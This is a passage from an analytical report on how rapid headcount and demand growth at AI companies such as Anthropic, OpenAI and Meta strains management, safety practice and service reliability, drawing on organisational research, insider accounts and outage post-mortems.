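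Firms may avoid this by building the structure early. One founder in the Stanford study began her job as chief executive by writing an employee handbook, and she set up systems fit for a far larger company. Her firm kept its bureaucratic model and had low turnover, although it had grown little by the time the researchers visited.

The timing of growth also matters. *When do startups scale* (Lee and Kim, 2024) treats a firm's first job posting for a manager or salesperson as the start of scaling. Firms that started scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. Lee and Kim found no evidence that starting early made firms more likely to be acquired or go public. They suggest that early scalers fail more often because they stop experimenting and commit to an idea that may be wrong.

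This has little bearing on OpenAI, which was seven years old when it released ChatGPT, or on Anthropic, which had only 85 employees in its second year. Of the five companies, xAI comes closest, because it released its first model within a year of its founding in 2023.

A more comforting study, *Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025), examined 7,962 employees at 263 start-ups. Job satisfaction first rose with workforce growth and then fell. It peaked at growth of about 138% a year, or a doubling every 9.6 months, according to Syracuse University's *The Hidden Cost of Startup Growth* (2025). Anthropic's growth works out at 169% a year, only a little past the peak, where satisfaction should still vary little with growth.

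But the same growth rate adds far more people at a larger firm. Growth of 138% means 69 new colleagues at a firm of 50 and 2,760 at a firm of 2,000. Bort and colleagues also found that rapid sales growth lowered satisfaction indirectly, through problems with managers' performance, and Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than its staff.

### The case for growing too fast

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, made the opposite case with Chris Yeh in *Blitzscaling* (2018). Blitzscaling means putting speed ahead of efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain. They accept nearly all of the points above about the disorder this causes. Their advice includes tolerating bad management, launching products that embarrass the founders and leaving some problems unsolved while staff deal with more dangerous ones. They think the disorder can be worth it because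 in certain markets the first company to get big takes most of the profit, leaving very little for a well-run company in second place.

Hoffman and Yeh attach conditions to this advice. The market must be very large, margins must be high, and the company needs a cheap way to reach customers. Ideally, the product also has network effects, so it becomes more useful to each customer as others join. The company should already have a product that people clearly want and operations that can grow with demand. They also list signs that a company should stop, such as growing more slowly than its market or declining output per employee.

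AI companies easily meet some of these conditions. The market is enormous, and Anthropic's revenue per employee has risen steeply. It is doubtful that they benefit much from network effects, because a chatbot, unlike Facebook, is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it. OpenAI got big first, but Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue within four years of ChatGPT's release. If being first does not secure the market, companies have much less reason to tolerate the disorder of growing fast.

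Lee and Kim's findings do not settle the argument, because a strategy can fail more often than its rivals and still pay investors well if its rare successes are big enough. Phys.org's *Despite the desire to reduce the risk of imitation* (2024) reports that the link between early scaling and failure was strongest for platform companies, which blitzscaling ought to suit best, but it also names Facebook and Uber as firms that made fortunes this way. Investors can spread their money over a hundred companies while they wait for a rare success, but the people affected by a company's mistakes cannot spread their risk like that. Hoffman and Yeh do ask founders to treat systemic risks, those that could spread beyond the firm, with more care than ordinary ones.

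### How safe practice erodes

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how organisations can move towards an accident without anybody choosing to. He pictured everyday work as a point moving around inside three boundaries. The firm goes broke if the point crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and the work stops being safe if it crosses the third.

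Managers push away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and employees drift away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both movements lead towards the third. People notice costs and workload every day, but often discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. Several layers of protection make that boundary even harder to see, because someone who skips one check notices no problem as long as the others hold.

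A company whose customer base grows faster than its staff faces both pressures. Rasmussen's account predicts that its checks will become shorter or less careful without anyone announcing a decision to lower the standard.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people inside NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the design allowed for no damage to them. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and went on flying. Every safe return made further erosion easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the "normalisation of deviance". In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a joint failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had gone looking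 for managers who knowingly broke them.

Fast growth would speed this up. Suppose an AI company tests each new model for ten working days, releases one every two months, and cuts the testing time by a tenth each time. Each cut would be too small to make anyone resign. After seven cuts, fourteen months later, the test takes less than five days. If staff double every 8.4 months and nobody leaves, only about 31% of the staff at that point were there for the ten-day test. The rest compare today's test with the last one and see nothing unusual.

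Vaughan's work also complicates the charge that AI companies accept harm for the sake of speed. In a case like the shuttle's, there may be no document in which anyone expected a death and went ahead, only a series of exceptions that each looked reasonable. The lack of such a document would not show that the company had been careful. Its fault would be failing to recognize the danger, which differs from the fault in the motto because Facebook's engineers knew they were breaking things.

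Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies grow used to trusting AI agents that act on unreliable or even malicious text, because they mistake the absence of a successful attack so far for security. His argument is plausible, but it relies on examples and does not measure how common the habit is.

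Theories built on disasters are biased because they leave out the many organisations that must have let their standards slip without ever having an accident. Some organisations also stay safe while taking on many new staff. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* and found that they ran very dangerous flight operations reliably even though their crews changed constantly. Training never stopped, and even junior sailors could halt a landing. But a carrier's crew does not double every eight months, and its new sailors fill existing jobs, while a growing AI company has to create many of the jobs it fills.

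### What capital and AI tools change

None of the growth researchers studied a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The median firm in the Stanford turnover data had about 40 employees. The Dutch firms averaged 14,000, but they expanded over a quarter of a century. The researchers measured profits, failures, departures or whether employees said they were happy, but none measured harm to the public.

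The findings on survival apply least well to AI companies. A start-up that scales too early fails when its money runs out, and investors have given AI companies more money than any firm in these samples had. Enough capital can let a company survive that mistake, though with an expensive delay. Capital can't make up for a lack of trust or experience in the same way, so Dierickx and Cool's argument still mostly applies, as does Greiner's warning about easy money.

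AI tools could ease Penrose's limit by reducing the number of recruits a company needs to hire and train. An assistant that has read all of a company's code and documents may also help newcomers learn faster. At Anthropic's pace of growth, cutting the learning time from twelve months to six would reduce the number of recruits per experienced employee from 1.7 to 0.6.

However, someone has to check what the tools produce, and Anthropic's own researchers found that human attention had already become the bottleneck. So the scarce resource is the same one Penrose identified, with more work competing for it. Greiner doubted in 1998 that information technology had changed the basics of his model. But he was thinking of systems that deliver data to managers, and his view may not hold for an agent that does a recruit's work.

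NASA's engineers had a specification that the seals should not erode, so Vaughan could measure later practice against it. Drift is harder to measure at AI companies because nobody knows exactly where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies for a new model. A safety framework written in advance gives the company and outsiders a standard to compare later practice with. If the company rewrites the framework whenever practice changes, outsiders also need the old versions.

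### The predictions

Six predictions follow for a company that doubles every eight or nine months. Disorder is easy to find in any company growing that fast, so almost anything could seem to confirm these predictions. Each one therefore needs an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring slows after each burst, and quality suffers most in jobs that take long to learn | Penrose | Several years of even growth with no loss of quality in those jobs |
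| The company runs short of trust and firm-specific knowledge even when it has ample money and computers | Dierickx and Cool | Recruits who do such work as well as veterans within weeks |
| Managers have to reorganise again before the last reorganisation has settled | Greiner | One structure that works through two or more doublings |
| Changing the founding terms of employment drives out long-serving staff | Baron and colleagues | Departures that do not rise after such a change, or that come mainly from recent recruits |
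| Safety checks weaken in small steps, without any decision to weaken them | Rasmussen and Vaughan | Checks that keep their length, and their power to stop a launch, through the busiest periods |
| The disorder buys a lasting lead over competitors | Hoffman and Yeh | Rivals that catch up within a few years |

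## What insiders report about managing the growth

People who have worked inside the companies are the best sources for checking these predictions, but few of them describe the work in public, and confidentiality agreements restrict those who do. Vendrov (2026), who held a junior job at Anthropic in late 2022 and early 2023, wrote down very little at the time. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, he warns that his stories lean towards emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers those best and partly because telling them stays within the spirit of the agreements he signed. If other former employees choose their material in the same way, their accounts will cover how the work felt better than who approved a particular launch.

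Executives can say more, but they have a reason to make their company look good because they need to sell shares and recruit staff. Their admissions of problems are therefore more credible than their praise, although an executive who blames problems on fast sales growth is also advertising that growth.

### OpenAI between 1,000 and 3,000 people

French-Owen published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving the company. He had seen a start-up grow before, as a co-founder of the software company Segment. He wrote that "everything breaks" when a company grows as quickly as OpenAI had, including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way the company ships products. Willison (2025), in a short post about the essay, also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, wrote that he had not seen such detail about OpenAI's culture anywhere else, which makes the essay valuable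 but also hard to check.

According to French-Owen, nearly all of OpenAI's leaders were doing drastically different jobs from those they had two or three years earlier. He attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to this alone. The figure is a guess by someone who had been there for a year, but it is a reason not to assume that every resignation stems from a feud or a protest.

When French-Owen joined OpenAI in 2024 and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. By the time he left, the company had one and was also bringing in more senior managers from outside. Greiner would expect both changes in a company that has outgrown informality, though perhaps not within a single year. Almost all communication ran through the chat program Slack (French-Owen received about ten emails during his time there), and he regularly read news about OpenAI in the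 press before anyone announced it internally.

OpenAI had no central committee for technical decisions. The team planning to do the work usually made these decisions, often without asking permission, so several teams would build the same thing. French-Owen recalled three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the company decided to launch one. He also saw about half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

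Duplicate prototypes can be worthwhile. If each has a 30% chance of becoming a good product, a single team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Six queue libraries offer no such benefit, because one good library would be enough. Each needs its own maintenance, and if they share a security flaw, someone has to find and fix it in all six.

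The code was uneven as well, ranging from libraries that Google veterans had designed for enormous scale to throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Nobody enforced a common style across the company. The main server program had become "a bit of a dumping ground". The automatic checks on the shared code failed more often than French-Owen expected, and some tests took half an hour. He thought these problems were solvable and said that OpenAI was putting a lot of work into them, but he thought they tend to get worse when a company grows very quickly.

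Many of OpenAI's engineers had come from Meta, and he thought the company resembled early Facebook, with a hit consumer product, young infrastructure and a desire to move fast. Engineers had even built their own version of TAO, the system Facebook uses to store the connections between its users. If Gergely is right that Facebook kept its engineering habits for several years after it dropped the slogan, some of these engineers will have learned their trade under those habits. This directly links Facebook's way of building software to an AI company's, but it isn't evidence that the two companies have the same attitude to harm.

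OpenAI took Codex, its coding agent, from the first lines of code to a public product in seven weeks. In November 2024 the company had set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025, and by February it was feeling pressure from a booming market for such tools. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave, and a week later managers merged two teams, which he called slightly chaotic. The combined group had about 17 people: eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people from sales and marketing, and a product manager. Most nights French-Owen worked until eleven or midnight, got up with a newborn at half past five, and was in the office again at seven. He also worked most weekends.

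On the last night, five of them stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the main server program, which took hours, and came back at eight for the announcement. In Rasmussen's terms, the team was pressing hard against the workload boundary. Tired people make mistakes, and a program that takes hours to deploy may also take hours to repair. However, the team switched Codex on with flags, settings that turn a feature on for users without installing new code. Staff can usually switch a flag off in moments, so Codex was probably easier to withdraw than the server program underneath it.

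OpenAI's size was partly an advantage. When the Codex team asked for help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. French-Owen also admired the calm of ChatGPT's engineering managers, who seemed to have seen everything. He supposed running such a fast-growing product had trained them. This fits Dierickx and Cool's point that existing know-how makes it easier to acquire more.

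He thought outsiders underestimate how much safety work OpenAI does. He saw many people building safety systems, mostly against practical dangers such as self-harm, hate speech, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Fewer people worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power. OpenAI had not published most of this work, and he wanted it to release more.

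French-Owen mentions no safety tests in his account of the Codex sprint. He was describing the engineering, so this hardly suggests that nobody ran any, but we can't tell from his account whether a check ever conflicted with the launch date. He also believed that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. Vaughan found much the same at NASA, so standards can slip even when people mean well. French-Owen left on good terms, said he might return, and in a later post called his opinion of the company "admittedly biased", so his complaints are easier to trust than his praise.

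### Success disasters at Anthropic

In Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic's $1B to $19B growth run* (2026), Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, says he spends about 70% of his time on what staff call "success disasters", which are failures caused by demand growing faster than the company can handle. They occur in attracting users, getting them started and charging them. He says the work is emotionally hard even though all the charts point upwards.

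The 70% is one man's estimate, and his job naturally attracts such problems, so it is not a reliable figure for the whole company. It still leaves him a day and a half in a five-day week for work that might prevent the next emergency, including long-term pricing and deciding which products to promote.

Forecasting caused trouble too. In Avasare's second week, in late 2024, the company was planning its 2025 revenue. Staff had prepared a base case and an aggressive case. Amodei pushed the aggressive one and said the real figure could be much higher. People were alarmed, and Avasare thought it impossible, but it happened. A manager who had sensibly hired for the base case would have had far too few people.

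What staff learn also goes out of date quickly. Avasare's team might test ways to introduce new users to a model and redesign the sign-up process around the results, but the next model can make those results irrelevant. In Dierickx and Cool's bathtub analogy, know-how is water that drains while the company adds more. Avasare says recruits must also discard 50% to 70% of how they used to work. If so, experienced recruits help less than their CVs suggest.

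AI tools have moved the shortage from engineers to product managers and designers. Avasare describes a standard team of five engineers, one designer and one product manager. The product manager decides what the team should build and gets other departments to agree. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the engineers produce two or three times as much, equivalent to ten or fifteen engineers. (Avasare says fifteen to twenty, so he is either rounding up or assuming a larger gain.) He estimates that the product manager now does the work of one and a half to two people. For each product manager's worth of work, there are therefore five to ten engineers' worth of output to guide, compared with five before. Avasare says product managers and designers are both "absolutely squeezed".

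His team responds by handing some product management work to engineers. If a project needs two weeks of engineering time or less, the engineer acts as its product manager, including talking to the security and legal teams. The product manager stays responsible for longer projects, and probably for short ones that are very controversial.

This rule sorts projects by effort, but a small change can be dangerous. The rule also loosens as engineers get faster. If an engineer's output triples, a project that once took her five weeks takes less than two and drops below the limit, although nobody has changed the rule. Rasmussen described this kind of erosion. But Avasare's team works on things like sign-up pages and prices, and he gives no reason to think that the people who test new models for danger follow the same rule.

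Avasare estimates that his team now ships 60% to 80% of its work without a requirements document, and he says he hates documentation. For large projects, he still insists on a 30-minute meeting at the start, where the legal team, the safeguards team and others raise their concerns.

Getting departments to agree has been harder to speed up than writing code. After one difficult meeting, Anthropic's head of design joked to Avasare that even when AI can do everything, it will still be impossible to get six people in a room to agree. Some managers now have Claude search the company's Slack messages for teams whose plans conflict. The head of the enterprise team used this method to find several cases where people would have wasted effort or duplicated work. In 2025, OpenAI seems to have found duplicate projects mostly after people had built them.

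Avasare was recruiting during the interview, and Lenny's Newsletter discloses that its host may be an investor in the companies he discusses. Neither gives Avasare a reason to invent a shortage of product managers, though describing the work as urgent could make the jobs more appealing.

### How Anthropic tries to keep its culture

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he spends a third to 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture. With 2,500 employees, the company had grown too large for him to be involved in every model and product. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, then takes questions. His topics range from the company's models to world politics. He also writes in a Slack channel, often about worries staff raised in internal surveys.

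He addresses everyone at once because he has too little time to speak with each person individually. If he works 60 hours a week and devotes 40% of them to culture, he has 24 hours a week for it. Divided equally, that is nearly five minutes per person for 300 people, 35 seconds for 2,500, and 16 seconds for the 5,300 who worked there by the end of September.

The talks also spare him from passing messages down a chain "six levels deep", as he put it. They are less useful for passing concerns up. For an engineer who wants to tell leadership that a test was too short, the questions, the surveys and the staff's own channels matter more.

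Avasare says every employee can have a "notebook" channel and use it like a private Twitter feed, posting unfinished thoughts that any colleague may read. One employee who disliked something Amodei said at an all-staff meeting objected in Amodei's own notebook and started a long debate. Managers also use notebooks to teach. Avasare wrote a post about being willing to give up revenue for safety, quality or the brand, and engineers who joined later could read it. He says this prevents "drift", in which so many new people arrive that the company's strategy changes without anyone deciding to change it.

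Such openness makes problems easier to spot, but an employee who wins an argument on Slack may still be unable to delay a launch. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, whose critics say that constant frankness can make employees more guarded. New recruits have the most reason to be guarded, because they have not yet seen what happens to people who object.

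Anthropic also relies on choosing the right people, and Amodei said he can speak freely because the company tries to hire people it trusts. In 2022 the founders could judge candidates themselves. Vendrov remembers a co-founder taking him aside after lunch for a long talk about how to make AI go well, and says he decided to join during it. The company added about 2,800 people, net of departures, in the roughly 32 weeks between Amodei's interview and the end of September. If the seven co-founders had divided up one-hour interviews with that many people, each would have spent about twelve hours a week on them, not counting the candidates they rejected. Other people must now do most of the judging, and many of them are new themselves.

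Amodei said in February that Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job" of holding together, but more than half of the people who worked there in September joined after that. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), another article about the interview, highlights his admission that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

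By November, reports from former staff were less positive. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, where people already shared many assumptions about the dangers of AI. With headcount doubling every 8.4 months, people who were there two and a half years ago make up at most 8% of the staff today. The typical view within the company could therefore change a great deal even if none of them changed their minds. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

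Three former employees are a tiny sample, since between about 400 and 750 people left Anthropic in the year to September 2026 if SignalFire's retention figure is right. Those with a grievance are also the most likely to talk to a reporter. Avasare's account has the opposite bias. He says he hasn't met any colleague who has mentally checked out, but people who lose faith in a company tend to leave it, so the colleagues he meets will mostly be believers. Both accounts could be accurate, since a recruit can be devoted to Anthropic's success but care less about the dangers that worried its founders.

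### Meta's compressed change without growth

Meta went through a similar upheaval in 2026 by reorganising its existing staff. It cut about 8,000 jobs in May, or 10% of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 people to AI projects, according to Small (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’*. These figures imply that Meta had about 80,000 employees before the cuts and reassigned nearly one in ten of those who stayed.

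Relative to its size, Anthropic absorbs more people than this. At its recent pace of hiring, a tenth of its staff have been there for less than five or six weeks. But the 7,000 people Meta moved outnumber Anthropic's whole workforce, and many of them had not asked to move. HRD's *‘We’ve made mistakes’*, citing Wired, describes engineers in Applied AI Engineering, a unit of about 6,500, who felt Meta had forced them to make puzzles and code for training AI models.

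That unit reportedly had up to 50 employees for each manager. A manager who met each of them for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours a week doing so. At 50 to one, 6,500 engineers need only 130 managers, compared with about 800 at the more usual eight to one. Under Penrose's theory, this looks like bad timing, because the engineers knew the company but had to learn a new job, and Meta had given them very few people to learn it from.

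On 12 June Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that Meta had made mistakes "and will almost certainly make more" (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). He promised to look for new roles for employees Meta had assigned to train AI and to reduce the number of employees per manager. He said Meta would also spend more on team events and hold a large hackathon in July. He said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 but did not want to overpromise.

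He also defended the smaller teams, arguing that because Meta had created new roles for people, it could cut teams down knowing that it could transfer some of them back if it had gone too far. This applies "move fast and break things" to staffing, since it assumes that Meta could reverse a mistake quickly and with little lasting harm. That may be right for a team that turns out to need three more engineers, but it is wrong for the 8,000 people Meta dismissed. It is probably also wrong for the trust of those who stayed, because an engineer who has been transferred unwillingly will have less faith in the next promise of stability.

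An engineer who joined Meta to build products and now writes training exercises is working under changed terms of employment. Based on their Stanford research on start-ups, Baron and colleagues would expect such a change to make more long-serving staff leave. But Meta is hundreds of times larger than the firms they studied, and layoffs would make it hard to tell from a simple count of departures whether this was happening.

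### Which problems come from growth

| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | News sometimes reaches the press before it reaches staff | Recruits may not absorb the company's strategy | Leaders admit mistakes weeks after the restructuring |
| Authority | Whichever team does the work makes the technical decision | Engineers stand in for product managers | Up to 50 employees share one manager |
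| Hiring and staffing | Good research managers are scarce | Product managers and designers are scarce | Engineers move into jobs they did not choose |
| Duplicated work | Several prototypes and half a dozen similar libraries | Overlapping plans, some of which Claude finds in time | No clear example |
| Unequal stakes | Veterans tend to see a research laboratory, newer staff a business | Early staff came for safety and received cheaper shares | Some staff kept their work while others lost it or had to move |

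Most of Meta's staff were not new, but it still had trouble with communication, authority and trust, so rapid hiring cannot be the only cause of such problems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sudden change seems to be enough to cause them. Duplicated work is the problem most likely to come from fast growth in particular, because new hires don't know what already exists. But OpenAI also let teams start projects without permission, which would lead to duplicated work at a company of any size.

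The financial stakes of early and late hires differ most at Anthropic. Ignoring dilution, shares received when the company was worth $10 billion have risen about a hundredfold at a market value of $1 trillion, while those received at the $965 billion valuation of the 2026 funding round have gained almost nothing. It is hard to say whether an early or late hire would be more willing to delay a launch. The early employee can afford to resign on principle but has far more to lose if a delay hurts the share price. Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. Such a pledge weakens the financial motive for those who sign it, but it does not give late hires a stake comparable to that of early ones.

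At OpenAI, employees differ more in what they think the company is for. French-Owen wrote that the longer they had been there, the more they saw it as a research lab or a non-profit for the public good.

Insiders' accounts fit Penrose's prediction about scarce, slow-to-learn jobs fairly well. French-Owen said that good research managers were extremely valuable and very rare, because they have to connect many separate experiments into one large training run. Anthropic is short of product managers for a reason Penrose did not consider. Engineers with AI tools can overload a manager even when the company hires nobody.

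Some evidence counts against the prediction that firm-specific knowledge will run short. According to Every, an engineer who keeps OpenAI's data systems reliable now spends more of her time turning what she knows into instructions that Codex can follow. After the release of GPT-5.5, another OpenAI team set up Codex to query an internal data system for approved colleagues who could not write database commands. If that works widely, a recruit can use some of a veteran's knowledge on the first day. It probably works better for repairing a data pipeline than for judging whether a colleague's safety objection is serious.

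Greiner's prediction of repeated reorganisation fits Meta best, because by mid-June Zuckerberg was promising to undo part of the May restructuring. The idea that veteran employees leave because their terms of employment have changed remains mostly untested, because French-Owen's 70% figure concerns leaders whose jobs outgrew them, and none of these insiders has figures on who left and how long they had worked there.

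The most important prediction for judging whether the motto still fits is that safety checks weaken in small steps. Avasare's two-week limit shows how this could happen without anyone deciding it, but the limit applies only to product changes. To show the same for safety tests, a witness would have to know how long a particular test took in 2024 and in 2026. Employees who know this are probably the ones most restricted by confidentiality agreements.

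Avasare's account of Anthropic counts against Hoffman and Yeh's prediction of a lasting lead. He says Anthropic was for years the smallest and worst-funded of the main competitors, and that it had built a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but chose to hold it back for safety reasons. He thinks it caught up by concentrating on coding and business customers, which it did partly because it could not afford to do everything.

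## What operating records show: capacity, outages and AI-written code

When ChatGPT or Claude fails, its maker posts the times on a public status page. After a serious failure, the company may also publish a post-mortem, in which engineers explain what went wrong and what they will change. The companies write these records themselves and choose which failures to explain at length. But a large outage is hard to hide because customers notice within minutes and outside firms monitor the services. ThousandEyes, one such firm, reported that Claude began returning errors around the world at about 14:20 UTC on 23 June 2026 (*Anthropic Outage Analysis*, 2026).

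### From demand to usage limits

An AI company needs processors available when a customer asks a question, because it can't prepare the answers in advance. But it has to arrange most of its computing capacity months or years ahead, so its past forecasts limit how many people it can serve today.

Amodei told a developer conference in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year. He blamed its shortage of computing capacity on first-quarter growth at an annualised rate of "80x", according to VentureBeat. Tenfold annual growth means growing 1.78-fold in a quarter, but at the 80x rate Anthropic roughly tripled. Usage at the end of March would have been nearly 70% above plan. If Anthropic had bought only the capacity it had planned, it could have served only about 60% of that demand. It surely had some reserve and could have diverted processors from research, but few companies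 keep two-thirds more capacity than they expect to need.

A company in this position can ration requests or let them fail, and Anthropic's customers experienced both. They complained of increasingly strict usage limits, and in April Anthropic admitted that "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" had hurt reliability, particularly at peak hours.

Anthropic had ordered far more capacity, including up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, but it expected most of this in late 2026 or 2027. In May it therefore rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, which his rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired in February. This added 300 megawatts, only 3% of those ten gigawatts, but Anthropic could use the site's 220,000 processors within a month. At the same time, the company announced that it would double Claude Code's five-hour limits on most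 paid plans and end the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, 2026). The timing is good evidence that a real shortage caused the limits.

xAI had the opposite problem, because Grok never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. Yet Grok's users repeatedly met "high demand" errors in 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Grok Service Outages Spark Frustration in 2026* (2026). Both can be true if Grok ran on other machines, or if xAI had reserved its processors for training. An error message about high demand is therefore weak evidence that a whole company is short of capacity.

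### What uptime leaves out

Uptime is the percentage of time a service was working. Anthropic (2026) posted 90-day figures on 10 June and higher ones on 26 August. OpenAI (2026) gave averages for December 2025 to March 2026. The last column converts each percentage into hours of downtime over 90 days.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Hours lost per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 |
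| Claude chatbot | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 |
| Claude API (for other companies' software) | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 |
| Claude Code | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.02% | 21.2 |
| Claude Code | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 |

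The figures that make ChatGPT look many times more reliable than Claude cover periods that barely overlap, and OpenAI's end before its outages of April and July. OpenAI also averages across all its models, customer tiers and types of error, so the failure of one model hardly changes the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in nine months. That is about 55 every 90 days, which could add up to less than two hours of lost service only if most of them affected a small part of the product or a small share of users.

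Comparing Anthropic with its own earlier record is safer. The hours its chatbot lost to outages fell by almost half between the two dates, while revenue was still growing fast. Anthropic's incident log shows no incidents on two of the fifteen days to 10 June, five of the fifteen to 26 August and nine of the fifteen to 17 November. These counts are crude because a four-minute overload gets the same entry as a failure that lasts all morning. They still suggest that a fast-growing company can become more reliable once its capacity catches up, although the improvement may instead have come from engineers fixing the worst faults.

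Uptime misses two kinds of failure. When a customer reaches a usage limit and can't use the service, the company normally still counts the service as working, so usage limits can improve the uptime figure while customers get less. A model that answers promptly but badly also counts as working.

### A lost network and a forgetful model

On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine update restarted the network software on many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. The software conflicted with another program and removed the network routes connecting the servers to everything else. Alarms went off immediately, at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time, according to OpenAI's post-mortem. At 1:45 a.m. about 5% of requests were failing, but between 2 and 8 a.m., when much of Europe was at work, the failure rate peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API.

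Engineers had no emergency tool to reconnect the servers quickly, so they began reinstalling the servers' software at 2 a.m. Service was close to normal by 8 a.m., but full repair took until 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the outage began. OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on these servers and promised faster recovery tools and regular disaster drills.

Claude Code began to give worse results in the spring of 2026 without triggering an alarm. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced users' complaints to three separate changes.

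| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The bug came from a change meant to make idle sessions cost less to resume. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, and Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own employees, who use the product daily. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

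Customers noticed the fault before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic says it began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company made no effort to fix the problem when users first raised it.

The server failure lasted 15 hours and the lower reasoning setting 34 days, and releasing early does more harm when a fault lasts longer. Servers that don't respond also produce no bad answers, whereas some customers presumably kept faulty code that Claude wrote in those weeks, which repairing Claude Code would not have corrected.

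Anthropic had tested the instruction about short replies for several weeks, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one measure of quality. Like Facebook in 2014, Anthropic concluded that it needed more stability. It has since promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

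### Whether growth caused the failures

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry but that the Claude Code problems had "specific technical causes". That is a fair description of the bug. But all three changes should have saved computing, through shorter reasoning, less text to process again, and shorter replies. Anthropic gave other reasons for the first, chiefly that long waits made the program look frozen. A company with plenty of idle processors would have had less reason to economise, so the shortage may have contributed to a failure in which no server ran out of capacity. (The bug wasted computing in the end, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored work. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.)

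OpenAI's post-mortems from 2026 are a better test because they separate what started each outage from what made it spread. On 20 April, a temporary fault overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and automatic retries made the overload worse. OpenAI (2026) admitted that the system had too little spare capacity. Service took an hour and 42 minutes to recover. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, cloud maintenance removed one copy of a database and the remaining copies could not handle the work, which caused a 57-minute outage.

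Growth can cause this kind of failure without anyone noticing beforehand. Suppose three copies of a database share the work, each running at 60% of capacity. If one fails, the other two run at 90%, and customers notice nothing. If traffic then grows by 12%, each copy runs at about 67%, which still looks comfortable, but losing one would now push the other two just over 100%. OpenAI's revenue grew by more than 12% in the second quarter of 2026, so a safety margin that was adequate in spring could have disappeared by summer. OpenAI responded by checking explicitly that its services can survive the loss of a copy.

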